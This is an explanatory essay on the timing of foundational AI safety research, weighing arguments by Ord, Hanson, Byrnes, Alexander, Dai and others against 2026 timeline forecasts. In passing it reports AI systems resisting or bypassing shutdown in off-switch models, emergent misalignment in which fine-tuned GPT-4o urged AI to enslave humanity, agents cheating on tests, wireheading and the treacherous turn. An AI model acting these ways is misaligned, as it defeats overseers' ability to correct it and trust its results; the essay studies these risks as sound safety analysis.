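# When to start foundational AI safety research, and how far the work can be divided

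## What foundational research is and why its timing is disputed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of it today is empirical alignment research, in which researchers experiment on existing AI models, find ways the models go wrong, and test remedies. A smaller part is foundational research, in which researchers look for concepts, theorems or theory meant to hold for future systems too, including ones nobody yet knows how to build. Since the early 2010s, people in the field have disagreed about when to do foundational research and whether more people, more money or, lately, AI agents would speed it up.

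### A theorem and an experiment

The off-switch game is a small, clear example of foundational work. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when that reason disappears. Their model has one human, one robot and one possible action, whose value to the human is a number U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, and the robot's sole objective is the best outcome for the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

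A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do by deciding alone. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the bad case. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some chance to both good and bad outcomes. The proof did not require a robot, and the result applies to any machine that meets the assumptions, however it is built.

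The 2016 theorem depends heavily on those assumptions. One is that the human chooses well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Another is that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition. In its main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files that works properly on only one of two operating systems. The user knows which system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code fits. The pair's average score is 1 if the assistant always asks permission, but 1.75 if it runs the older type of code without asking and asks only about the newer type. So even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational user will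 sometimes bypass the switch. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. The 2016 theorem is still true, but it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system and its users fit the model.

The empirical work of Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), by contrast, required a capable model to train. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they trained language models to write code with security holes and then asked them about other things. After the training, one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old system, wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from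 0% before. Some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and co-authors had first described the effect in a conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported that it did not appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security class. The researchers could not explain why the bad behaviour spreads.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction based on how other people can check the work. They can check empirical research with experiments and mathematical research with proofs. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research has neither when somebody must judge it, so people judge it by thinking and arguing, a method with a weak record in philosophy and politics. Foundational research includes both mathematical and conceptual work. Any competent mathematician can check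 the proof in the off-switch game, but people have to argue about whether a single all-knowing human is a sensible simplification. Carlsmith also notes that ideas about deceptive models, and about supervising models on work that people struggle to check, began as theory and became easier to test as models improved, which is a point in favour of waiting.

### Serial and parallelisable work

Serial work has steps that must follow one another, so extra people cannot shorten it below a minimum time. People or machines can divide parallelisable work among themselves and do it simultaneously. Constructing a twenty-storey building involves both kinds. Each floor of the frame rests on the one below, so if a floor takes two weeks, the frame takes forty, even with a second crew. Painting the rooms might also take one painter forty weeks, but twenty painters can do it in two. The philosopher Toby Ord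 used the storeys of a skyscraper to make this point about research in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project.

If a project contains S years of serial work, followed by P person-years of work that divides perfectly, then n people need S + P/n years to finish it. Hiring more people shrinks P/n towards zero but does not change S.

Doubling the number of researchers at once usually produces less than twice the progress, a loss called the parallelisation penalty. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the penalty is worse for ideas than for goods. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing. Trammell is writing about research on AI capabilities, where some experiments must wait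 for the results of others and a large group must also avoid duplicating its own work. Better coordination tools can help a field make use of more researchers, but inventing those tools is itself research and takes time.

The literature on the off-switch game contains both serial and parallel work. The 2016 paper used a template that its authors had published earlier, and the 2024 paper could not have existed without the 2016 one, so these steps had to happen in order. After the game was published, different researchers relaxed different assumptions, and in principle none of them had to wait for the others. These assumptions were that human and machine share exactly the same payoff, that human mistakes follow one particular formula, and that asking the human carries no penalty. The eight years between 2016 and 2024 don't measure serial work either, because perhaps nobody tried the problem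 sooner. This makes S very hard to estimate from the history of a field.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave illustrative numbers for the split in *a note about differential technological development*, treating theory as the mostly serial part. A commenter replied that once someone has invented a framework for the problem, many engineers can probably work on it in parallel. On this view, the hard part comes at the beginning, before anyone knows what the tasks are.

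### Why the two questions are one

Suppose that dangerous systems will arrive in twenty years and that making them safe takes fifteen years of steps in strict order. Work must then start by year five, and a funder who arrives in year twelve is seven years too late, even with unlimited money. If the work instead takes 300 person-years and can be divided freely, a hundred people could begin in year seventeen and finish on time, and they would know far more about the systems than anyone did at the start. That knowledge matters because it is hard to tell what form distant problems will take, which Ord calls nearsightedness, and this lowers the value of early work on specific problems.

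Hiring cannot make up for a late start if the work is mostly serial, but waiting for better information does less harm if the work is mostly parallelisable. Waiting still has a drawback, because some of the people hired later must be research leads, who can set a direction and supervise others. Leads need research taste, the judgement to choose good questions, definitions and experiments, and people usually take years to acquire it. Even parallelisable research can therefore be delayed by the time needed to train leads.

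In serial work, the later steps may have to begin again if the first definition is wrong. An early start leaves time to discover the mistake and recover, but it also means choosing that definition when people know least about what later work will require of it. Starting early is worth much less to someone who expects the first choice to be close to random.

### Four positions

Defenders of the first position say the research should start now because nobody knows how many steps remain and theory need not wait for machines. The draft explainer *Why should we prepare for human-level AI technology now* cites Claude Shannon, Alan Turing, Andrey Kolmogorov and Judea Pearl, who developed basic theory with few working implementations to look at. The essay *Agent foundations* similarly argues that once people had a useful definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without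 checking against reality. The comparison holds only if agency also has such a definition, which critics doubt. A more modest argument for starting now concerns present systems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wants a theory of how training shapes a model because without one developers proceed by trial and error.

Others would build capacity first. They accept that the problem is serious but doubt that anyone can yet tell which part of it to work on, so they would put early effort into people, money and influence, which stay useful whatever the problem turns out to be. Ord's 2014 essay is the best-known statement of this view. For a funder, the question becomes what share of its capital to spend each year (the spending schedule).

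Others would wait for concrete problems. The same explainer reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has compared worrying about AI safety now to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. This argument is strongest when the technology is far off and its design unknown. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, once held much the same view, and the explainer quotes Bengio's account of giving it up in 2023. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio had cut the estimated time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. This was a change in forecast, so Bengio could have kept the principle of waiting for a concrete problem and concluded that the wait was over.

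The last position is to leave most of the work to AI agents. Alignment research in which they do much or all of the work is called automated alignment research. Carlsmith argues that an AI that safely does this research as well as the top human experts should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that it could then help with the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build such an AI mainly through experiments, without major conceptual advances first. If so, the human share of foundational research could be small. The main objection, from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is that even AI agents with no intention to sabotage the work could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Trammell's ceiling also applies, since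 a million AI agents are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. Faster or more insightful agents might shorten the serial steps, but adding more agents would not.

Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form, and a funder can pay for all of them except complete waiting. Object-level reasoning means judging a research programme by the technical problem and the content of the work, while sociological reasoning means judging it by its people, incentives, institutions and history.

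### Where timelines stand

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Most of the well-known arguments about when to start were made when that seemed decades away. Ord's 2014 essay relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading AI researchers in the sample was 2050. Even "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years then, according to an essay by Helen Toner that Ord cites in *Broad Timelines*.

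Forecast timelines are now far shorter. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only an even chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

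Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The estimate is loose, since METR would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But several simpler extrapolations, some of which do not use METR's figure, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

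Forecasts differ and change, which is a reason not to rely on a single year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January that the same group had moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034 by the end of 2025. Ord, writing in 2026 before the November update, gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord's essay also lists foundational research among the kinds of work that take years to produce benefits. If the AI Futures Project is right, any chain of human research that still needs five years will finish too late without a slowdown, and much of the old case for starting early now depends on the chance that the forecast is wrong or that governments and companies delay AI development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI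 researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

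## Toby Ord's 2014 case for building capacity first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked how much the value of work depends on when people do it. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Ord wrote about such risks in general, with AI as the main example. He advised people worried about them to spend more of the next decade's effort on improving their skills, growing their numbers and setting a direction, and to leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades.

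### Five factors

Nearsightedness is the only one of Ord's five factors that favours waiting. His example is a woman who believes AI is the largest risk and spends ten years working on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another risk was greater, that she chose a minor part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy instead. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but Ord thought she had exposed herself to bad luck that she could have avoided by waiting.

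Course setting means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, redirecting it. Ord gave the example of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They might be training specialists to fight one particular risk when they need people with more general skills. The sooner they notice, the less training they waste.

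Self-improvement by a person or organisation works in much the same way. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Ord also counted better time management and political influence as self-improvement, as long as the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. For an organisation, the most valuable improvement may be a lower risk of collapse.

Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, and so pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour faster, because recruits recruit others. Ord expected a young movement to grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached most of the people who were easy to interest, and thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement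 that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

The last factor is serial depth, a reason to start early that Ord illustrated with a skyscraper. He was least certain of this factor. The business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most, which is a weak reason to start three decades ahead, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem. Nate Soares later built a model of AI safety around this factor.

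Ord also roughly estimated the size of these effects. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He did not say whether he was comparing that work with late research or early research. If he meant late research, early work on growth or direction is worth more than 100 times as much as early research. If he meant early research, it is worth 10 times as much. Ord's estimates are judgements based on a horizon of 25 to 35 years, which he took from the expert survey's median dates.

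### One researcher-year in 2014

An example shows how much depends on that horizon. Suppose a funder in 2014 can pay for one year of either research or recruiting. Suppose also that a year of research done at the deadline is worth 1, and that this value halves for every nine years earlier the research is done. A year of research done 30 years ahead is then worth about 0.1, in line with Ord's estimate.

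A year of recruiting has an even chance of bringing in one person who would not otherwise have joined. The recruit takes four years to become productive and then does research until the deadline. The last W years of research before a deadline are worth about 13 × (1 − 2^(−W/9)). With 30 years to go, the recruit does 26 years of research, worth about 11, and the even chance of success halves this to an expected 5.6. Apart from the one-tenth, these inputs are invented for illustration.

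| Assumptions | Year of research | Year of recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years to the deadline | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 years to the deadline | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 years, and the recruit is productive after one | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 years, and the research attracts a recruit just as often | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Recruiting is more than 50 times as valuable as the alternative with 30 years left, equal to it at about five and a half years, and slightly worse at five. Its advantage shrinks because researchers can see the problem better as the deadline approaches, and a recruit who needs four years of training has hardly any time left to work. Recruiting experienced people who need only one year to adjust is still the better choice at five years, so a short horizon weakens the case for persuading undergraduates much more than the case for hiring professors.

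Few assumptions make research a better choice than recruiting with 30 years to go. Even if nearsightedness is rejected and a theorem proved in 2014 is as useful as one proved in 2044, the recruit would contribute 26 years of work, so recruiting would be better unless its chance of success were below about 4%. The parallelisation penalty would reduce this advantage, since the recruit joins a larger field. Serial depth could make research the better choice if the year of research is the first step in a chain that needs all 30 years.

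### Research that builds capacity

Ord made exceptions for some early research. People may need to study a risk in detail to learn whether it is credible and which parts deserve attention. Good early papers may give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. They also help with fundraising and recruitment, and Ord thought it would be extremely difficult to keep a movement going if its work stayed too abstract for long. In each case he valued the research for its effects on direction, skills or growth, so he did not think the exceptions changed his overall argument.

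A commenter on the Global Priorities Project essay, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave research a larger role than the essay did. The commenter argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter also argued that people learn things by trying a problem that they wouldn't learn by planning, and that a group that saves its effort for later may have disbanded by then.

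Ord's essay already contained part of this objection, as the commenter acknowledged, but the difference in emphasis affects how much research a funder would support. In the last row of the table, research is slightly better than recruiting if it attracts people as well as a recruiter does, even when its results are worth only a tenth as much as later results. A funder who agrees with the commenter would pay for much more than a token amount of research in 2014 and judge it partly by who joined because of it. A funder who treats such research as an exception might pay for too little to attract anyone serious.

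### When nobody knows the date

Another commenter asked whether 25 to 35 years was a long time, and suggested that people who start sooner do a larger share of the total work. Someone replied that early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to their successors, so the advantage cancels out. That is right if the date is fixed, but if it is uncertain, the early workers may have no successors.

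Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, developed this point. Many people will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060, but only those already working can prepare for AI that arrives in a few years. He compared work on "AI soon", within 20 years, with work on "AI later", 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work is then worth about 1/r, where r is the total the problem will receive before the deadline. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is the product of three ratios:

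p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario and n measures how relevant present work will be to it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, direct work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

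A second model assumed that all work attracts more work at a steady exponential rate. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the researchers' median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The individual guesses varied so much that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the answer.

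Ord's dividing line fell in 2035, and his 2026 median of 2038 implies roughly equal odds for the periods before and after it. Replacing 0.22 with 1 and keeping the other medians gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. Both models then favour direct work on early AI, including the one designed to favour growth. A funder who followed Ord's advice in 2014 and planned for a single central date would have done too little of this work.

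### The advice in 2026

Even so, shorter timelines do not show that building capacity was a mistake in 2014. If the deadline turns out to be 2027, the horizon was 13 years, and in the worked example recruiting is worth 3.2 against 0.4 for research. The history of the technology also supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. As he noted in 2026, large language models and the transformer design behind them did not exist nine years earlier, so nobody in 2014 could have studied their particular faults. This is a weaker objection to early research on general results, such as the off-switch theorem, than to early research on specific systems.

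In 2014 Ord expected the best careers to change over the coming decades, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. If AI arrives in a few years, his reasoning implies that the time for technical work has already come, so the advice for somebody starting now would be different.

Ord does not think anyone should plan on having only a few years, so he did not draw that conclusion. In "Broad Timelines", he argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability widely over dates, and he points out that even forecasters known for short timelines do this. In March 2026 he gave about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so the risk that AI comes first removes only about a fifth of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's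 best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI.

Ord goes further in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), arguing that a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI might arrive early and still be clearly better than the alternative, if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. If a project that finishes too late is worth nothing and the quick alternative always succeeds, a slow project with k times the impact is the better choice when its chance of finishing in time is above 1/k. Somebody who is 85% sure that AI will arrive within five years should therefore still choose a five-year project with ten times the impact, but not one with three times.

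The multiplier is the weak point of Ord's case, because his examples are successes picked out afterwards. They are Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have joined, and the field of AI governance, which has grown from almost nothing to hundreds of practitioners in ten years. The average new organisation or field presumably does much worse. Both examples also had a decade or more to grow. In 2014 Ord contrasted capacity building with specific research, but his 2026 list of slow work includes foundational research, founding a field and training students, all of which lose value when the time horizon shortens.

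A commenter on Ord's essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argued that if AI comes early, the danger is greater, and planning is easier because the world will have changed less. They also argued that work aimed at early AI tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

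Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, questions the claim that effort matters most if AI comes soon. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each is. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Most arguments for prioritizing short timelines consider only the reduction in probability. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, and both estimates were highest for 2035, exceeding those for 2027 by 29% and 54% respectively. They thought very early AI was more likely to leave a handful of people in control, and late AI more likely to give authoritarian governments a large share of the future.

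Somebody who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, but that funders probably could not. Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. A gap of 30–50% is small compared with the differences in probability, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the difference in probability is enough to outweigh it.

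The growth Ord was counting on also depends on the time horizon. According to a footnote in the note's forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the number of effective altruists grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020. This fits his forecast for a young movement. At 15% a year, a movement would only double in five years, but it would grow 66-fold in 30 if it never plateaued.

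In the interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that the field prepare for every plausible arrival date for AI while individuals specialise. He says people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up just because AI might come first. He suspects that fear of looking foolish puts people off long projects. Cotton-Barratt had worried in 2015 that the same fear kept people from preparing for early AI, since they would probably spend 20 years preparing for something that never happened.

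Money is a harder problem for the capacity-first view because, however flexible it is, funders still have to turn it into research. Forethought doubts that they could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, with so little time to start projects or train people. They could usefully spend more if they had more time, or if AI workers were good enough to hire in place of researchers. Otherwise, a funder who saved for the critical years may find too little research to fund.

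## Robin Hanson's case for waiting

Like Ord, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would have put off most of the research, but he would also have put off building the field, which Ord wanted to start at once. He gave his reasons in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, and in a blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expected AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a good deal of effort when it did.

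### The argument in five steps

1. Money saved now grows. A sum invested today will pay for much more analysis later.
2. People will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would work, who would sell it, on what terms, or how it would fit into the economy.
3. Problems usually show themselves before it is too late to deal with them.
4. AI will improve gradually, and many competing suppliers will offer systems of similar ability.
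5. Early work on AI safety therefore needs a special justification, and the ones on offer are weak.

For the third step, Hanson used the example of cars. Each crash is small and local, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to prevent them. People who design nuclear plants study accidents that never happen, but they start from a particular design and ask which pipe might burst. Hanson thought people almost never do this usefully for a system they can describe only in the abstract. He compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that founding a field to study nuclear war would have been silly then, because people should start a field only about as long before it is needed as it takes to build one.

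Hanson drew his evidence for gradual progress from the history of innovation. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, was a jump, but not an unusual one by the standards of the previous 70 years of computing.

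Hanson relied on competition to limit the damage. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them where passengers are waiting, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI seizing control of a company or an army would be more serious, but he compared this to a coup by human managers or officers, which societies already know how to handle. Humans would also have AI advisers, and each AI would have AI rivals.

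Hanson accepted one justification for early work as logically sound. If a single system could suddenly go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, a scenario known as "foom", nobody could correct it afterwards or know in advance when it would happen, so the safety work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson debated foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known proponent, and thought it possible but much less likely than Yudkowsky did.

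Even so, Hanson thought some people should work on AI risk, so that they would notice when the time had come. He guessed that 10 to 100 would be enough. They could set up a system to track the signs, though he gave no threshold for raising the alarm. He worried more about the thousands of enthusiasts around those experts. He compared them to the people who have announced for 50 years that the time for space colonies has come, and said the public may not believe such people when it finally does.

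### Long timelines and gradual progress

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. His own arithmetic shows that a distant average date is not enough to justify waiting, so his case also depends on his belief in gradual progress. Suppose AI is expected to take 200 years on average. If it will arrive in a single leap that is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year and nearly a 10% chance within 20 years, which is a reason to prepare now. If progress is steady and takes 200 years in total, give or take 10%, the chance within 20 years is practically zero.

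Gradual progress isn't enough either. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 130-fold in a century but only 1.6-fold in ten years, so the first step loses most of its force when AI is near. Hanson's rule about fields also gives a different answer. If training research leads takes a decade or more and AI is 20 years away, the time to start training them has nearly come. His premises lead to roughly these conclusions:

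| | Gradual progress | A sudden leap |
|---|---|---|
| AI a century or more away | Wait, with a few people watching | Do some work now, since no year is safe |
| AI within about 20 years | Build the field now; research can wait if warnings will come early enough | Start everything now |

The interviewers asked Hanson about a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for making AI safe if it resembled the systems of the time. Hanson had no objection to the plan for somebody who expected those methods to produce human-level AI within 20 years, but he disagreed with that expectation.

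Most of his conclusion in 2019 therefore rested on long timelines, which now look too long. Hanson had extrapolated from researchers' estimates of how far their own specialities had advanced. He trusted these more than the 40 or 50 years that researchers gave when asked directly, partly because they gave much later dates when asked about most people losing their jobs. He also called Christiano's forecast of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years, and a 35% chance within 20, crazy and offered to bet against it, in the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. A date a century away is now at the far end of Ord's 80% interval from 2026, and the AI Futures Project expects AIs that are better researchers than any human to arrive in 2027.

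The forecast of gradual progress has done better, since AI has improved through a long series of models from competing companies. But there are fewer serious competitors than Hanson imagined. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 commentary by Alberto, describes a frontier dominated by two American companies. Gradual progress can also be fast, and small steps give people little time to react if they come every few weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

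### What researchers could study in 2015

Four years before the interview, the blogger Scott Alexander had argued for starting immediately. His essay had five premises: (1) humanity will eventually build human-level AI unless it destroys itself first; (2) progress will then continue to AI far above the human level; (3) such an AI will become so powerful that human survival depends on its goals; (4) useful research on those goals is already possible; and (5) that research should begin now, because waiting until the need is obvious would be unwise. Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three but only about 50% confident in each of the last two, which Hanson disputed.

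Alexander gave three examples to show that useful research was possible. The first was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button over and over to stimulate those parts, losing interest in everything else, and a machine that learns from rewards might likewise tamper with its reward instead of doing its job. The second came from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs might obey anybody who made a large enough threat, even an empty one. The third was an AI that takes orders too literally and, when told to bring about world peace, kills everyone.

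Alexander replied that researchers could study these problems without knowing what future AI would look like, because the problems affect broad classes of minds. Wireheading could affect anything that learns from rewards, and the Pascal problem could affect anything that makes decisions by formal mathematics. This is a good answer to the year-1000 comparison, because people in 1000 had no general theory that covered nuclear weapons.

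AI agents now often cheat on the tests their developers use to score them, which is close to what Alexander described. Pascal's Wager, another of the examples, has mattered much less in practice. An early start was enough to identify the cheating problem but not to prevent it, so the case for early theory also depends on what theorists, including those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went on to produce.

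Alexander also gave reasons not to leave the work to later researchers with better information. Besides a sudden takeoff, he feared what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI may behave well while people can still stop it, because cooperating is the best way to achieve its goals, and then change once they can't. This objection to Hanson's third step applies even if progress is gradual, since tests on weaker systems would be reassuring until it was too late. Alexander also argued that problems take longer to solve than people expect. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the median expert forecast of 2040 left only 25 years.

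### Whether money can replace time

Steven Byrnes answered the interview point by point in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), offered more as brainstorming than as a rebuttal. Byrnes agreed that there would be more safety work to do once people knew what they were building, but thought there was already plenty. For example, researchers could ask how to make an AI safe if its designers used something like existing reinforcement learning, or if they copied the human brain. They could also work out what it would mean for an AI to limit its impact on the world.

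Byrnes argued that some important decisions also come early, because today's research influences what kind of AI people eventually build. Researchers can abandon a line of work that is heading towards a dangerous design fairly easily while success is decades away. Once somebody has posted working code online, it's very hard to stop people everywhere from running it. An economist who waits for the finished product may learn more about it but have fewer choices left.

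Byrnes also doubted that citation counts reveal much about sudden advances. The Poincaré conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, remained open for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002, yet citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields. Hanson gave a partial answer in his 2022 post, where he accepted that progress on a narrow problem is often sudden but argued that many such jumps add up to smoother progress across a field as broad as AI. That argument is reasonable for AI as a whole, but less so for a narrow ability that is dangerous by itself, such as hacking.

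Byrnes's most important objection applied even if AI progressed gradually and gave plenty of warning. AI might develop over a decade or two, with worse accidents every year. After each accident people would propose fixes, but these would fail or make the AI less useful, so some developers would carry on without them. If dangerous AI takes N years and safety research takes N + 5, the research will finish five years too late even if people see the problem.

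The formula for research time from the first section makes this more precise. Suppose the danger comes L years after a clear warning. People need R years to agree on a response, and the research takes S years of serial work plus P person-years divided among n researchers. They finish in time only if

L > R + S + P/n

Suppose L is 5, R is 1 and P is 300. If S is 2, just over 150 researchers can finish before the danger arrives, but if S is 5, no number of researchers can. Hanson's third step shows only that L is greater than zero, so his case for waiting also requires S to be small.

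In the comments on Dai's post, Hanson wrote that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time, and that AI safety did not look like an exception. One commenter replied that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that 50 Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity 50 times as fast. Another thought that separate small teams might each have a chance at a breakthrough, in which case more teams would help. Nobody in the exchange had good evidence about whether more resources could make up for less time in alignment research, but Hanson's conclusion depends on that at least as much as on a forecast of AI progress.

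Dai had written the post to show that people could want urgent work without expecting a sudden takeoff. For instance, human property rights might not survive a large gap in ability between people and AIs. Making an AI safe might also be so costly that safe systems could never catch up with unsafe ones already in use.

In the comments, Dai added an argument for starting now that applies even on Hanson's timelines. The safest approaches to alignment seem to depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century or more. So even if AI is a century away, it would be hopeless to start after a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much, and expected people to do useful work once they could see the systems' actual form. Dai asked why the philosophical work could not complement that.

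Dai's estimate of a century is a guess, and it concerns only the safest approaches. It is also a weaker argument for starting early if AI is near. If the work takes 100 years and AI arrives in 2030, people who started in 2019 will have done 11% of it, compared with 4% for people who started in 2026. Someone who accepts the estimate and expects AI soon therefore has more reason to slow AI down, or to look for an approach that avoids the philosophy, than to expect seven extra years to be decisive.

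Dai had a separate objection to saving. Funders can invest money until they need it, but researchers who leave the problem alone today do not turn into more researchers later. Clear warnings will also attract other funders, so the saved money may add little. A commenter used similar reasoning to turn Hanson's view into a case for spending. If a gradual takeoff will bring ten times as much funding anyway, today's small budget should go towards preparing for a sudden one. The argument holds even if a sudden takeoff is no more likely than a gradual one, but it would not persuade someone who considers a sudden takeoff very unlikely.

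### The warnings of 2026

*Linkpost*, a 2022 forum thread about Hanson's post, includes an exchange between Hanson and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Kokotajlo had written a story about this year, "What 2026 looks like", and challenged Hanson to find the implausible part. Hanson read it and asked why anybody should prepare for such a world. Kokotajlo answered that the catastrophe would probably come a year or two after the story ended, when the chatbots would have become planners with superhuman skill at coding and persuasion.

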